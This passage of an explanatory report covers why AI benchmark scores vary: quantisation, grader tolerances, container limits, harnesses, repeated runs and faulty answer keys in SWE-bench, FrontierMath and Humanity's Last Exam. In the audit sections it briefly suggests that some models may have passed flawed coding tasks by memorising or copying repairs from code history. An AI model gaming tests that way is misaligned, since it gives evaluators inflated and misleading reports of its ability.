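Blagojevich and Sunderland included the compressed versions to separate random changes from the effect of *quantisation*, which means storing a model's numbers in fewer bits, usually 8 or 4, to save memory and time. Quantisation rounds the weights to a smaller set of possible values, only 16 for a 4-bit number, so the same errors are present in every run and may make the model worse on average. Changes in the order of addition affect each run differently and are about as likely to help as to hurt.

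BF16 alone doesn't seem to cause such a loss. Yuan and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answer the AIME problems 64 times in each of six configurations, using random sampling. Its average score was 54.9% in BF16, 54.5% in FP16 and 54.4% in FP32.

For quantised models, the number of changed answers is a poor guide to lost ability. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend looking at their direction. Let b be the number of items that the original model gets right and the quantised one gets wrong, and c the number that change the other way. If the two models are equally good, each changed mark is as likely to be a loss as a gain, so b behaves like the number of heads in b + c coin tosses. This is a one-sided version of McNemar's test from 1947. For large counts, one can calculate

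z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

and treat a value above 1.64 as significant evidence of a loss at the 5% level.

Blagojevich and Sunderland published these counts for two 4-bit versions of Clef on 31,275 questions. In the first version, 436 decisions got worse and 430 got better, so z is 6/√866, or 0.2, and there is no sign of a loss. In the second, 762 got worse and 560 got better, so z is 202/√1,322, or 5.6, and the model had clearly lost some ability, although its accuracy fell by only 0.65 points. In a control test, running the original model on the second version's server software changed 155 decisions but left its accuracy almost the same.

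The test works because both versions answer the same questions. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 8B on 25,282 items from six benchmarks. When they repeated the same command, 1.31% of the marks changed, so the difference between the two scores had a standard error of √(0.0131/25,282), or 0.07 points. Treating the scores as independent would give 0.44 points, too large to detect most of the losses that quantisation causes. They found the following:

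| Change to the model or testbed | Marks changed | Change in score (points) | Significant loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same command again | 1.31% | +0.02 | No |
| A100 processors instead of H100 | 2.73% | +0.14 | No |
| 8-bit model (FP8) | 8.71% | +0.04 | No |
| 8-bit attention and its stored data | 9.03% | −0.79 | Yes |
| 4-bit weights | 12.63% | −1.73 | Yes |

The two 8-bit versions changed almost the same number of marks, but only one of them made the model worse. A significant drop can also be caused by something other than the number format. The 4-bit version of a larger model, Llama-3.3 70B, scored 17.7% instead of 57.2%. Kübler and colleagues suspect a bug in the server program vLLM, because the drop was much smaller when they spot-checked the model in other software.

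*Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) reaches a more reassuring conclusion than its numbers support. No model lost more than 3.1 points on four reasoning tests, and the confidence intervals before and after quantisation overlapped. But overlapping intervals are a weak check when both versions answer the same items. For Llama 3.2-3B, Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all twelve scores were lower in a 4-bit format than in FP32. If the changes were random, about half of the scores should have risen.

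Losses can be larger on hard problems that need long reasoning. *ReQAT* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model scored 63.7% to 65.5% on AIME problems in BF16, depending on the amount of training, but only 54.4% to 57.7% after conversion to a 4-bit format. *ReQAT* proposes training the model with the 4-bit rounding already in place, which brought the scores back to between 65.0% and 68.0%. A benchmark score measured in one format may therefore not hold for the version that a provider serves.

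### Rounding in the grader and the answer key

Precision also matters when a grader compares numbers. In the 64-bit format that most programming languages use, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004. If a program writes that into the answer key and the grader compares text, a response of 0.3 is wrong. Graders therefore need a *tolerance*, the largest difference from the label that still counts as correct. A common rule accepts a response x to an item with the label y if

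|x − y| ≤ a + r|y|

where a is an absolute tolerance and r a relative one. Suppose the grader uses only an absolute tolerance of 0.01. If the label is 0.004, it will accept an answer of 0. If the label is 299,792.458, the speed of light in kilometres per second, it will reject 299,792. A relative tolerance of 1% gets both cases right, but if the label is 0 it accepts nothing except exactly 0, which is why the rule has two parts. A tolerance that is too wide lets bad methods through. At 5%, a model could calculate the area of a circle with 3 in place of π and still get the mark.

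Generated labels can contain rounding errors. Suppose a generator asks how far a car travels in 7 hours if it covers 100 km in 3 hours. The answer is 233.33 km, but if the generator's solver first rounds the speed to 33.3 km per hour, it produces a label of 233.1 km. A grader with a tolerance of 0.05%, or about 0.12 km, will then reject the correct answer and accept one from a model that rounded in the same place.

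The designer can avoid this by keeping exact fractions until the last step, or by choosing values that give whole-number answers, as the bakery template does. If the label has to be a rounded decimal, the tolerance should be at least half a unit in its last digit, so a label of 0.67 needs a tolerance of 0.005 or more. Evaluators can check the tolerance by marking the same responses again with half and with double its value. If many marks change, somebody should read those responses.

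When the grader is also a language model, its verdicts can vary for the same reasons the answers do. The same borderline response might pass when the server is handling few requests and fail when it is handling many.

### Three remedies

Evaluators can reduce the scatter in the model's answers in three main ways:

| Remedy | Cost | What can still change the score |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 computation | About twice the memory and time of BF16 | A few very close ties |
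| Batch-invariant execution | From about 4% more time to ten times as much | Different hardware or software |
| Many sampled runs | One full test for each run | Chance, which shrinks as runs are added |

FP32 keeps results mostly, but not perfectly, consistent across different processors and batch sizes. On the hardest programming problems, Yuan and colleagues found that 24% to 30% of the reasoning models' answers still diverged at some point, although the scores had a standard deviation of only about half a point. They also propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before using it. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and in their tests its scores were about as stable.

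Batch-invariant kernels can make the output bit-for-bit identical, but as *DiFR* (2025) points out, only if the model, software and device all stay the same. The kernels also aren't enough by themselves, because the server program may use a different kernel for a different batch. The deterministic modes built into vLLM and SGLang avoid this by always using one conservative kernel for each operation. With these modes, Xin and colleagues measured response times per token that were 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as with the standard settings.

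Newer methods are much faster, by their developers' own measurements. Xin and colleagues keep the fast kernels and fix only the values that determine which kernel the server uses. Their method takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard settings. *BlockLock* (2026) runs every request in a batch of the same shape, which adds 5.4% to 6.9% overhead in tests with batches of four.

A single greedy run is a poor estimate of ability, even in FP32 or on a batch-invariant server. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 43.3% of the AIME problems in every greedy FP32 run, but its average over many sampled runs was about 54%. Random sampling may suit this model better than greedy decoding. A greedy run also follows only one path through each problem, and repeating it exactly doesn't show how typical that path is.

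Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend sampling several answers to each question and reporting the average with error bars, if the evaluator has the resources. For the same model in BF16, the average score over 16 runs on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six configurations. With 64 runs, the standard deviation fell to 0.4 points. These error bars cover the model's randomness and the testbed's rounding, but not the uncertainty from testing on only 30 problems.

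Exact repetition is more useful for finding a bug or checking someone else's result, where any difference is informative. The paired test, together with a repeat of each version after a server restart, is better for deciding whether a quantised model has lost ability. One repeat may not be enough. When Blagojevich and Sunderland started one 4-bit version of Clef three times, two of the runs differed on 4 of the 2,400 decisions, while each differed from the third on 22. Evaluators who can reach a model only through an API usually can't choose its number format or kernels, so repeated runs are the only one of the three remedies they can use.

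## How do hardware, time limits and software settings change a score?

Rounding can change any language model's score, but an agent's score also depends on the testbed, which includes the computer it works on and the time limit. A model answering a multiple-choice question only has to read the question and reply. An agent repairing software has to install packages, run programs and respond to their output, and it can fail because the computer runs out of memory or time runs out.

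### One model under six resource limits

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of the tasks were failing because of faults in their *containers*, the isolated environments in which the agents worked. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's software killed a container as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the leaderboard's software let containers exceed it temporarily.

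Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts (1×) to no limit. It kept the Claude model, the harness and the tasks the same.

| Change in resources | Infrastructure errors | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| From 1× to 3× | From 5.8% to 2.1% | About +2 points (p = 0.40) |
| From 3× to unlimited | From 2.1% to 0.5% | Almost +4 points |
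| From 1× to unlimited | From 5.8% to 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

Up to about 3×, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Errors fell by 3.7 points but success rose by about 2, because most of the agents that crashed were not on track to solve the task. Beyond 3×, errors fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4. Even if every run saved from a crash had succeeded, more than 2 points of that gain would have come from something else. Anthropic's explanation is that the extra memory made the tasks easier by letting agents use methods that need a lot of it, such as installing large packages or running heavy test programs.

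One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some AI models start by installing a standard set of data science packages, and under tight memory limits they run out of memory before they write any code. Others write the mathematics using Python's built-in functions. Changing the memory limit could therefore change the ranking, because a tight limit favours models that write lean code and a generous one favours models that rely on large packages.

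The boundary at 3× is approximate. With a p-value of 0.40, the first 2 points could easily be chance, but the extra memory may still have had an effect. Anthropic saw the same pattern in its other models, though the size of the gains varied, and it has not rigorously tested other companies' models. It also ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each, and scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the memory. These tasks need less memory, so a smaller effect makes sense, but Anthropic doesn't report whether the difference was statistically significant.

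### Guaranteed memory and the kill limit

Container software has separate settings for the *guaranteed allocation*, which is the memory it reserves for a task, and the *kill limit*, which is the amount at which it shuts the task down. If an evaluator sets both to 2 gigabytes, a program that briefly needs 2.1 gigabytes ends the run. If the evaluator raises only the kill limit to 6 gigabytes, the same program keeps running, but one that needs 10 still fails.

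Anthropic recommends that benchmark makers specify both the recommended amount and the kill limit for every task. The gap should be wide enough to prevent accidental crashes, but narrow enough that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the recommended amount met this test. But the test needs many runs to be reliable. With few runs, even a difference of several points looks like chance, and the evaluator could approve a limit that makes the tasks easier.

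Terminal-Bench (2026) reports similar faults in its own version 2.0, in which eight tasks had too few resources for at least one valid solution to finish consistently. After the maintainers revised 28 tasks, the score of Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness improved by 12.1%. The revisions also corrected instructions and outdated software, so only part of the gain came from resources.

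### Time limits

A time limit makes the score depend on the speed of the model's server. Suppose a task has a one-hour limit and the agent needs to write 200,000 tokens. At 80 tokens per second it finishes writing in 42 minutes, but at 50 it would need 67 minutes, so it fails. Running the server in a deterministic mode might make answers more repeatable but lower the score, because each token can take up to ten times as long. Anthropic noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because the API was slower when traffic was heavy, but it hasn't measured the effect.

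Longer time limits can raise scores considerably. Claude Mythos Preview scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the standard limits, according to the summary page *Terminal-Bench 2.0*. It scored 92.1% when Anthropic used the corrected tasks and raised the limit to four hours, about four times the original. Because both the tasks and the limit changed, we can't tell from these scores how much of the gain came from the extra time.

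Terminal-Bench's third version told agents how long they had for each task, but its resource budgets were still too small for some of the work, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), by a contributor to the benchmark. For version 4.0, the maintainers followed Anthropic's method of running the tasks with far more resources than needed, then choosing limits that didn't affect the final scores. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, and Terminal-Bench reports that leading models rarely or never reach it. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did, and it used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

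Generous limits hide this difference in efficiency, so a score should be reported with the time and cost of the run. Changing the limits also makes old scores incomparable with new ones. Terminal-Bench now increases the first part of its version number when evaluators have to rerun the models, the second when they only have to regrade stored results, and the third when the old results remain valid.

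### The harness

The harness usually affects a score more than the container does. It supplies the prompts and tools and controls how much of a long conversation the model can see. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Epoch AI rates the effect of the execution environment as moderate and typically small. This fits Anthropic's results, where the 6-point gap appeared only between the most extreme settings.

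Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, recorded an even larger gap on the same benchmark. The open model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in nano-agent, a minimal harness that they wrote, but only 34.9% in another harness, R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview, which had been trained in R2E-Gym, scored 31.4% in nano-agent and 34.4% in R2E-Gym, so Devstral-2's lead shrank from 32 points to half a point when the harness changed.

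CAIS tested three sizes of GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro in two harnesses, Terminus-2, which gives the model only a command line, and OpenAI's own Codex:

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 |

Mini scores slightly higher than nano with the Terminus-2 harness and slightly lower with Codex. Readers can't correct for the harness by subtracting a fixed number of points, because each model gains a different amount from it. Epoch AI recommends using a shared harness to compare models, and using the leading commercial products to find out what the best systems can do. Evaluators who adapt the harness to each model risk tuning it to the test.

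### The model provider

An open model's score can depend on which company serves it. Epoch AI ran open models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. A chart in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* shows that GLM-4.6's scores ranged from about 80% to below 40%. Some providers refused requests because they received too many, cut answers short or allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. On one route, the reasoning-effort setting didn't reach Amazon's service, so gpt-oss-120B performed the same at all three effort levels.

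These gaps are larger than a careful evaluator would publish, because Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. For its public leaderboard, it normally makes sure that no errors remain. But it also found that providers served newer models noticeably worse, so the problem is greatest when a model is new and people most want independent results.

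Some apparent effects of settings are only chance. Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond and got scores between 74% and 80%. It found that the differences were not statistically significant on 198 questions, and that repeated runs with the same settings varied about as much. The Decoder nonetheless attributed the variation to the configuration.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

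In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3: 62.7% and 99.9%. These scores compare the number of moves the model needs with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results by harness and reasoning effort, including these:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
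|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ mainly in memory. In the Standard harness, the model has to choose which notes to keep as it plays. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and uses *compaction*, which summarises a conversation when it becomes too long.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how software settings affected the score of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%,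 with about a sixth of the output tokens.

The Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter measures how well one model plays with the memory features its maker designed for it. The 62.7% Standard score is therefore the one needed to rank GPT-6 Astra against other models. The higher Provider Adapter scores are more informative for customers who will use OpenAI's memory features.

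TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%.

The foundation originally kept custom harnesses off its official leaderboard because their designers could build the strategy into them. With a hand-crafted harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. This objection applies less to the Provider Adapter, because retained reasoning and compaction contain no instructions for particular games.

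### Repeating the same run

An agent's score also changes when an evaluator repeats a test without changing anything. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three open models in two harnesses at two temperatures, ten times each, on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 task runs. In each of the 12 configurations, the best and worst scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. The standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The standard deviation measures this variation better than the gap between best and worst, which tends to widen as runs are added.

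Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the scores steadier, because rounding and batch effects still changed some tokens. On one task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at this setting were identical for 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. Each command changes the agent's next input, so a small difference can grow. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, one model's score on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679 across runs that began from the same state.

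An agent's total score can stay steady from run to run while the set of tasks it solves changes. When *SWE-agent* (2024) ran GPT-4 six times on SWE-bench Lite, the scores averaged 17.9% with a standard deviation of 0.49 points, but the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once. Bjarnason and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the average alongside *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k*, the probability that all k succeed. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, the average was 34.4%, pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was 15.5%. Pass@5 is useful when somebody can check several attempts and keep a good one, and pass^5 when the agent must succeed every time.

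If σ is the standard deviation between runs and d is the true difference between two agents, the number of runs each agent needs is about

2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/d²

With σ = 1.5 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference at the 5% significance level requires 9 runs per agent, and a 1-point difference requires 36. The three models were mid-sized or large open models, and the leading commercial models may vary by a different amount.

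### Does a two-point lead mean anything?

Suppose two companies each run their own model once on the same 500 tasks and report 72% and 70%. If each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points. Two equally good models would score at least 2 points apart about a third of the time.

Suppose also that the companies used different resource limits, somewhere between 1× and 3×. On Terminal-Bench, this could shift the comparison by about 2 points in either direction. Extra runs reduce the chance variation but leave this shift unchanged:

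| Test conditions | Margin from chance | Possible shift from resources | Plausible true lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run each, different limits | ±4.2 | ±2 | −4.2 to 8.2 |
| One run each, same testbed | ±4.2 | 0 | −2.2 to 6.2 |
| Ten runs each, different limits | ±1.3 | ±2 | −1.3 to 5.3 |
| Ten runs each, same testbed | ±1.3 | 0 | 0.7 to 3.3 |

The 2-point lead clearly exceeds zero only with ten runs per model on the same testbed, and even then only for these 500 tasks. A claim about similar tasks in general needs a wider margin. If the companies also used different harnesses, scores could shift by more than 10 points, and you could learn almost nothing about the models from a 2-point lead.

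Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points until evaluators have documented and matched the testbeds. Even a 3-point lead can be due to chance if each model is run only once. In this example, two equally good models on the same testbed would differ by at least that much about one time in six.

A very small lead is unreliable even when the models use the same harness. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard of September 2026, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2% with a shared harness. First and third place were four tasks apart out of 500.

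### What a score report needs to state

Developers often publish scores side by side that they produced in different ways. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* notes that Google averaged Gemini 3's SWE-bench Verified results over 10 trials, while Anthropic has switched between 5 and 10 trials for GPQA. A reader can compare two scores only if each report states:

- the exact model, its reasoning effort and sampling settings, and the provider and API that served it
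- the harness and its version, including the prompts, the tools and how it handles long conversations
- the processors, guaranteed memory and kill limit for each task
- the limits on time and tokens, and how often the agent reached them
- the agent's access to the network
- the version of the benchmark, and any tasks the evaluator left out
- how many runs failed because of server or container errors, and whether the evaluator repeated them or counted them as failures
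- the number of runs per task, how the evaluator combined them, and the standard deviation between runs

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* covers many of these points. It lists the tools and token limits, describes the container and explains that 16 of the 500 tasks don't run reliably on Epoch AI's computers. Its change log shows that in February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its harness, environments and token limits and retested key models, whose scores rose significantly. Without the log, a reader could have mistaken that rise for progress in the models.

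## What if the hidden answers are wrong?

A score can be wrong even if the model has never seen the answers and the testbed works perfectly, because the answers may be wrong. Secrecy helps keep answers out of training data, but it also makes mistakes harder to find, because only the evaluator and a few reviewers can check the answers. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, is private except for 12 problems. Epoch AI reviewed the set in 2026 and found errors in 42% of the problems.

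Publishing a benchmark doesn't guarantee that anyone will correct it. Auditors have also found many errors in three public benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in more than a hundred subjects. Models may already have trained on a public benchmark by the time someone checks it carefully.

### Wrong keys, unclear questions and bad tests

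The simplest fault is a wrong answer key. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an HLE item about excitons, which are pairs of opposite charges bound in a semiconductor. The reference solution mixed up three energies and gave a negative value for the Rydberg energy, which sets how tightly the pair is bound. The corrected value is 0.5 electronvolts.

A question can also be ambiguous. Another HLE item concerned speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose tokens for a target model to accept or reject. The item asked what fraction of the tokens the target accepts if the same model is both draft and target. The original answer was "less than 1", because different kernels would give the two copies slightly different probabilities. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory, and classed the old answer as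 an error. But kernels do round differently, so the old answer is defensible for real hardware. The question should have specified whether it was about theory or real hardware.

In coding benchmarks, the hidden answer is a set of tests, which can be too narrow and reject correct solutions. OpenAI gives an example from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. The task was to make its diagram tool read type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the task description, so a working solution that uses another name fails.

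Tests can also be too broad and require features that nobody asked for. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original programmers had fixed three problems in one function, but the task describes only one. Models often fixed that problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

Other tests check too little. OpenAI found tasks in SWE-Bench Pro whose tests don't fully check the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. These faults raise scores, while the other faults mostly lower them.

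### How wrong keys lower the ceiling

Suppose that a share e of the keys reject correct answers, and that these items are as hard as the rest. A model with a true accuracy of a then scores about

a(1 − e)

If 10% of the keys are wrong (e = 0.1), a perfect model scores 90%. Two models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% score 81% and 72%, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 9. If 30% of the keys are wrong, they score 63% and 56%, and the evaluator needs nearly four times as many items to tell them apart as reliably as with correct keys, assuming the two scores are independent.

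The formula assumes that a model never matches a wrong key. If it matches a share g of them, the score is

a(1 − e) + eg

A model can therefore score above 1 − e only by matching some of the wrong keys. It might do so by guessing on a multiple-choice item or by making the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. If it matches many wrong keys on open-ended questions, it has probably seen the keys. Wrong keys thus work like the random keys of a capped benchmark, although they are unintentional. Evaluators who know which keys are wrong can measure g directly.

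OpenAI found 82 flawed tasks among the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. If correct solutions always failed these tasks, a model that solved all 500 correctly would score 83.6%. The best score was 80.9% when OpenAI published its audit in February 2026, but by September Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0%, or 485 tasks, on one leaderboard. If that leaderboard used the original tests, the model passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed tasks.

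This fits the evidence that models had memorised some of the repairs, but it doesn't prove that they had. OpenAI described the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, and a capable model might sometimes pass one by guessing the name or behaviour that the test requires.

### What the coding and mathematics audits examined

The percentage that each audit reports depends on which items the auditors looked at:

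| Benchmark | Items examined closely | Faulty items | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 did not solve consistently | 82 | 16% of 500 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 tasks that an automated filter flagged | 200 or 249 | 27% or 34% of 731 |
| FrontierMath | The full set of 350 problems | 147 | 42% |

For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI ran o3 64 times and had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 tasks that it didn't solve consistently. They found 59.4% of these tasks flawed, which means that at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed. Some readers have mistakenly applied the 59.4% figure to the whole benchmark. Tests for the tasks that o3 solved consistently are unlikely to reject correct work, but they may accept bad work. Many of the faults were missed before the benchmark's release, even though three experts had reviewed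 every task.

OpenAI then audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, as described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and the models' attempts. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

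Nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks in the same depth, so the audit can't show how many faults the filter missed. The engineers also knew that every task they saw had been flagged, which may have made them more inclined to call it broken. Mixing in some unflagged tasks, without telling the engineers which ones they were, would have tested for both problems.

The top score on these tasks had reached 80.3%. Some of the broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes. The agents put these at 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers put them at 9.4%. The other broken tasks, roughly a quarter of the benchmark, make it hard for correct work to pass, which would limit honest solutions to a score of about 75%. The leading model therefore probably passed some tasks that an honest solution would fail. Agents that copied repairs from the code history could easily have passed such tasks.

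Epoch AI's review was broader. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after people had checked the flags, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems in June and removed 12, a total of 42%. The rate was similar for the main set (128 of 300) and the hardest problems (19 of 50). Epoch AI hasn't published how many of the errors were wrong keys, so the 42% can't simply replace e in the formula.

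### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

HLE's selection process tends to concentrate errors. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that contributors could submit a question only if leading models failed it. A $500,000 prize pool rewarded the best questions. Reviewers then checked whether each question followed the guidelines, but they weren't expected to verify the full solution.

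A question with a wrong answer key almost always passes the difficulty filter, because a model that answers correctly appears to fail. Suppose people write 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models can solve 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to 21%.

In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI to check HLE's biology and chemistry questions against published literature. It concluded that about 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

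The HLE team replied with its own figures. It had twice recruited students from leading US universities to solve a sample of 200 questions, and had revised the set after each round. The team estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way for a sample of 200. For biology, chemistry and health, it put the rate at about 18% when several reviewers and the question's author discussed each case, and at 25% when one dissenting reviewer was enough to count a question as disputed. The team argues that FutureHouse's method resembled the less reliable single-reviewer version.

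The makers are right that a single reviewer can miss something. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that confirmed the answer. But the makers also defend questions based on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders often can't verify from the literature. If nobody else can confirm an answer, a model's disagreement with it is weak evidence that the model is wrong. If the disputed answers are wrong, even the makers' estimate of 15.4% would limit a model that answers every question correctly to a score of about 85%.

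Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba examined all 2,500 questions. They verified 668, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores, so the 1,143 figure overstates how many hidden answers were wrong.

Their test results allow a better estimate of the share of questions that changed. On the text-only questions, GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points across the whole set and 38.04 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones made up 9.95/38.04, or about 26%, of the set. Results for most of the other models give almost the same share.

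Alibaba's corrections may favour answers that models tend to give, because the team used models to help check and repair the questions. GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% on the corrected questions but 43.3% on the whole revised set. HLE's difficulty filter could also explain this gap. HLE accepted only questions that models failed, so an easy question could get in if its answer key was wrong, and models would then do well on it once the key was corrected. Alibaba's own model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, gained 8.2 points, a typical amount.

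The gaps between models didn't grow as the simple formula predicts. Gemini 3 Pro led Grok 4.1 by 20.5 points before the revision and 19.2 points after it. With the old labels, Gemini scored 19.0% on the faulty questions and Grok scored 8.3%, so g was not zero and differed between models. Some of the faults were formatting errors that may have left the question answerable. Gemini may also have learned some of the published answers. We can't tell from these scores how much each explanation contributed.

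### The bias from checking only failures

Auditors usually start with items that strong models fail, because wrong answer keys are most common there. This saves effort but mainly finds faults that lower scores. If auditors never check the items that models pass, they will miss tests that accept bad work.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, of which 100 reject every answer and another 100 accept every answer. A model with a true accuracy of 80% gets 640 of the 800 sound items right and also passes the 100 lenient ones, so it scores 74%, which is 6 points too low. If auditors repair only the items that reject every answer, the model passes another 80 and its score rises to 82%, which is 2 points too high.

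An audit based on one model's failures may also favour that model, because it corrects the wrong keys that lowered that model's score but may miss those that lowered only its rivals' scores. To avoid both problems, auditors can check failures from models by several developers, along with a random sample of passes. The sample also lets them estimate the error rate among items nobody had reason to suspect.

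### Finding errors without publishing the answers

Evaluators can find many errors in an answer key before release by having other people solve each problem without seeing the answer, as Zhang and colleagues did for GSM1k. This works well for school mathematics but is slow for FrontierMath, where a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days.

Dropping every disputed item also makes the test easier. If 100 of 1,000 keys are wrong and a solver gets 80% of the other 900 items right, the solver will disagree with the 100 wrong keys and with 180 correct ones. Those 180 are probably among the hardest items. Having another expert settle each disagreement is better, although solvers and authors can still misread an item in the same way.

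If a test is already in use, the evaluator can ask outside experts to audit it under a confidentiality agreement. The auditors could publish the error rate and the kinds of fault without revealing any items. AI models make such audits cheaper, and OpenAI reports that they now find faults that were once too expensive to look for. But sending private items to a commercial model exposes them to its provider, unless the evaluator runs the model itself or uses an enclave. Epoch AI's review found many errors, but it wasn't an independent audit because Epoch AI built the benchmark.

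Item statistics can help auditors decide where to look. One simple measure, borrowed from educational testing, is the *discrimination index*:

D = (share of stronger models that match the key) − (share of weaker models that match the key)

If 2 of 10 stronger models and 9 of 10 weaker ones match a key, D is 0.2 − 0.9, or −0.7, and somebody should check the item. If no model matches the key, D is 0 whether the key is wrong or the question is very hard, so auditors should read the models' answers. If models from several developers all answer 1/12 and the key is 1/2, the key is suspect, though models trained on similar text can share a mistake.

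These statistics need many models' results on each item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam* provides a table of 19 models' results on 1,792 HLE questions, but only 39% of the entries are filled in. That leaves about seven models per question, too few for a reliable index.

A model's stated confidence gives another clue. When Zhai and colleagues repaired questions with faulty wording, models' average confidence rose by 1.8 to 11.1 percentage points. These are averages over many questions, and such small shifts can't identify a particular faulty item. Auditors might learn more from questions where several models confidently give the same answer but it doesn't match the hidden one.

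### Correcting a benchmark already in use

Evaluators have to number each corrected version of a test, as Terminal-Bench does, and regrade or rerun earlier models. Otherwise readers may mistake a score increase caused by the corrected answer key for progress in the models.

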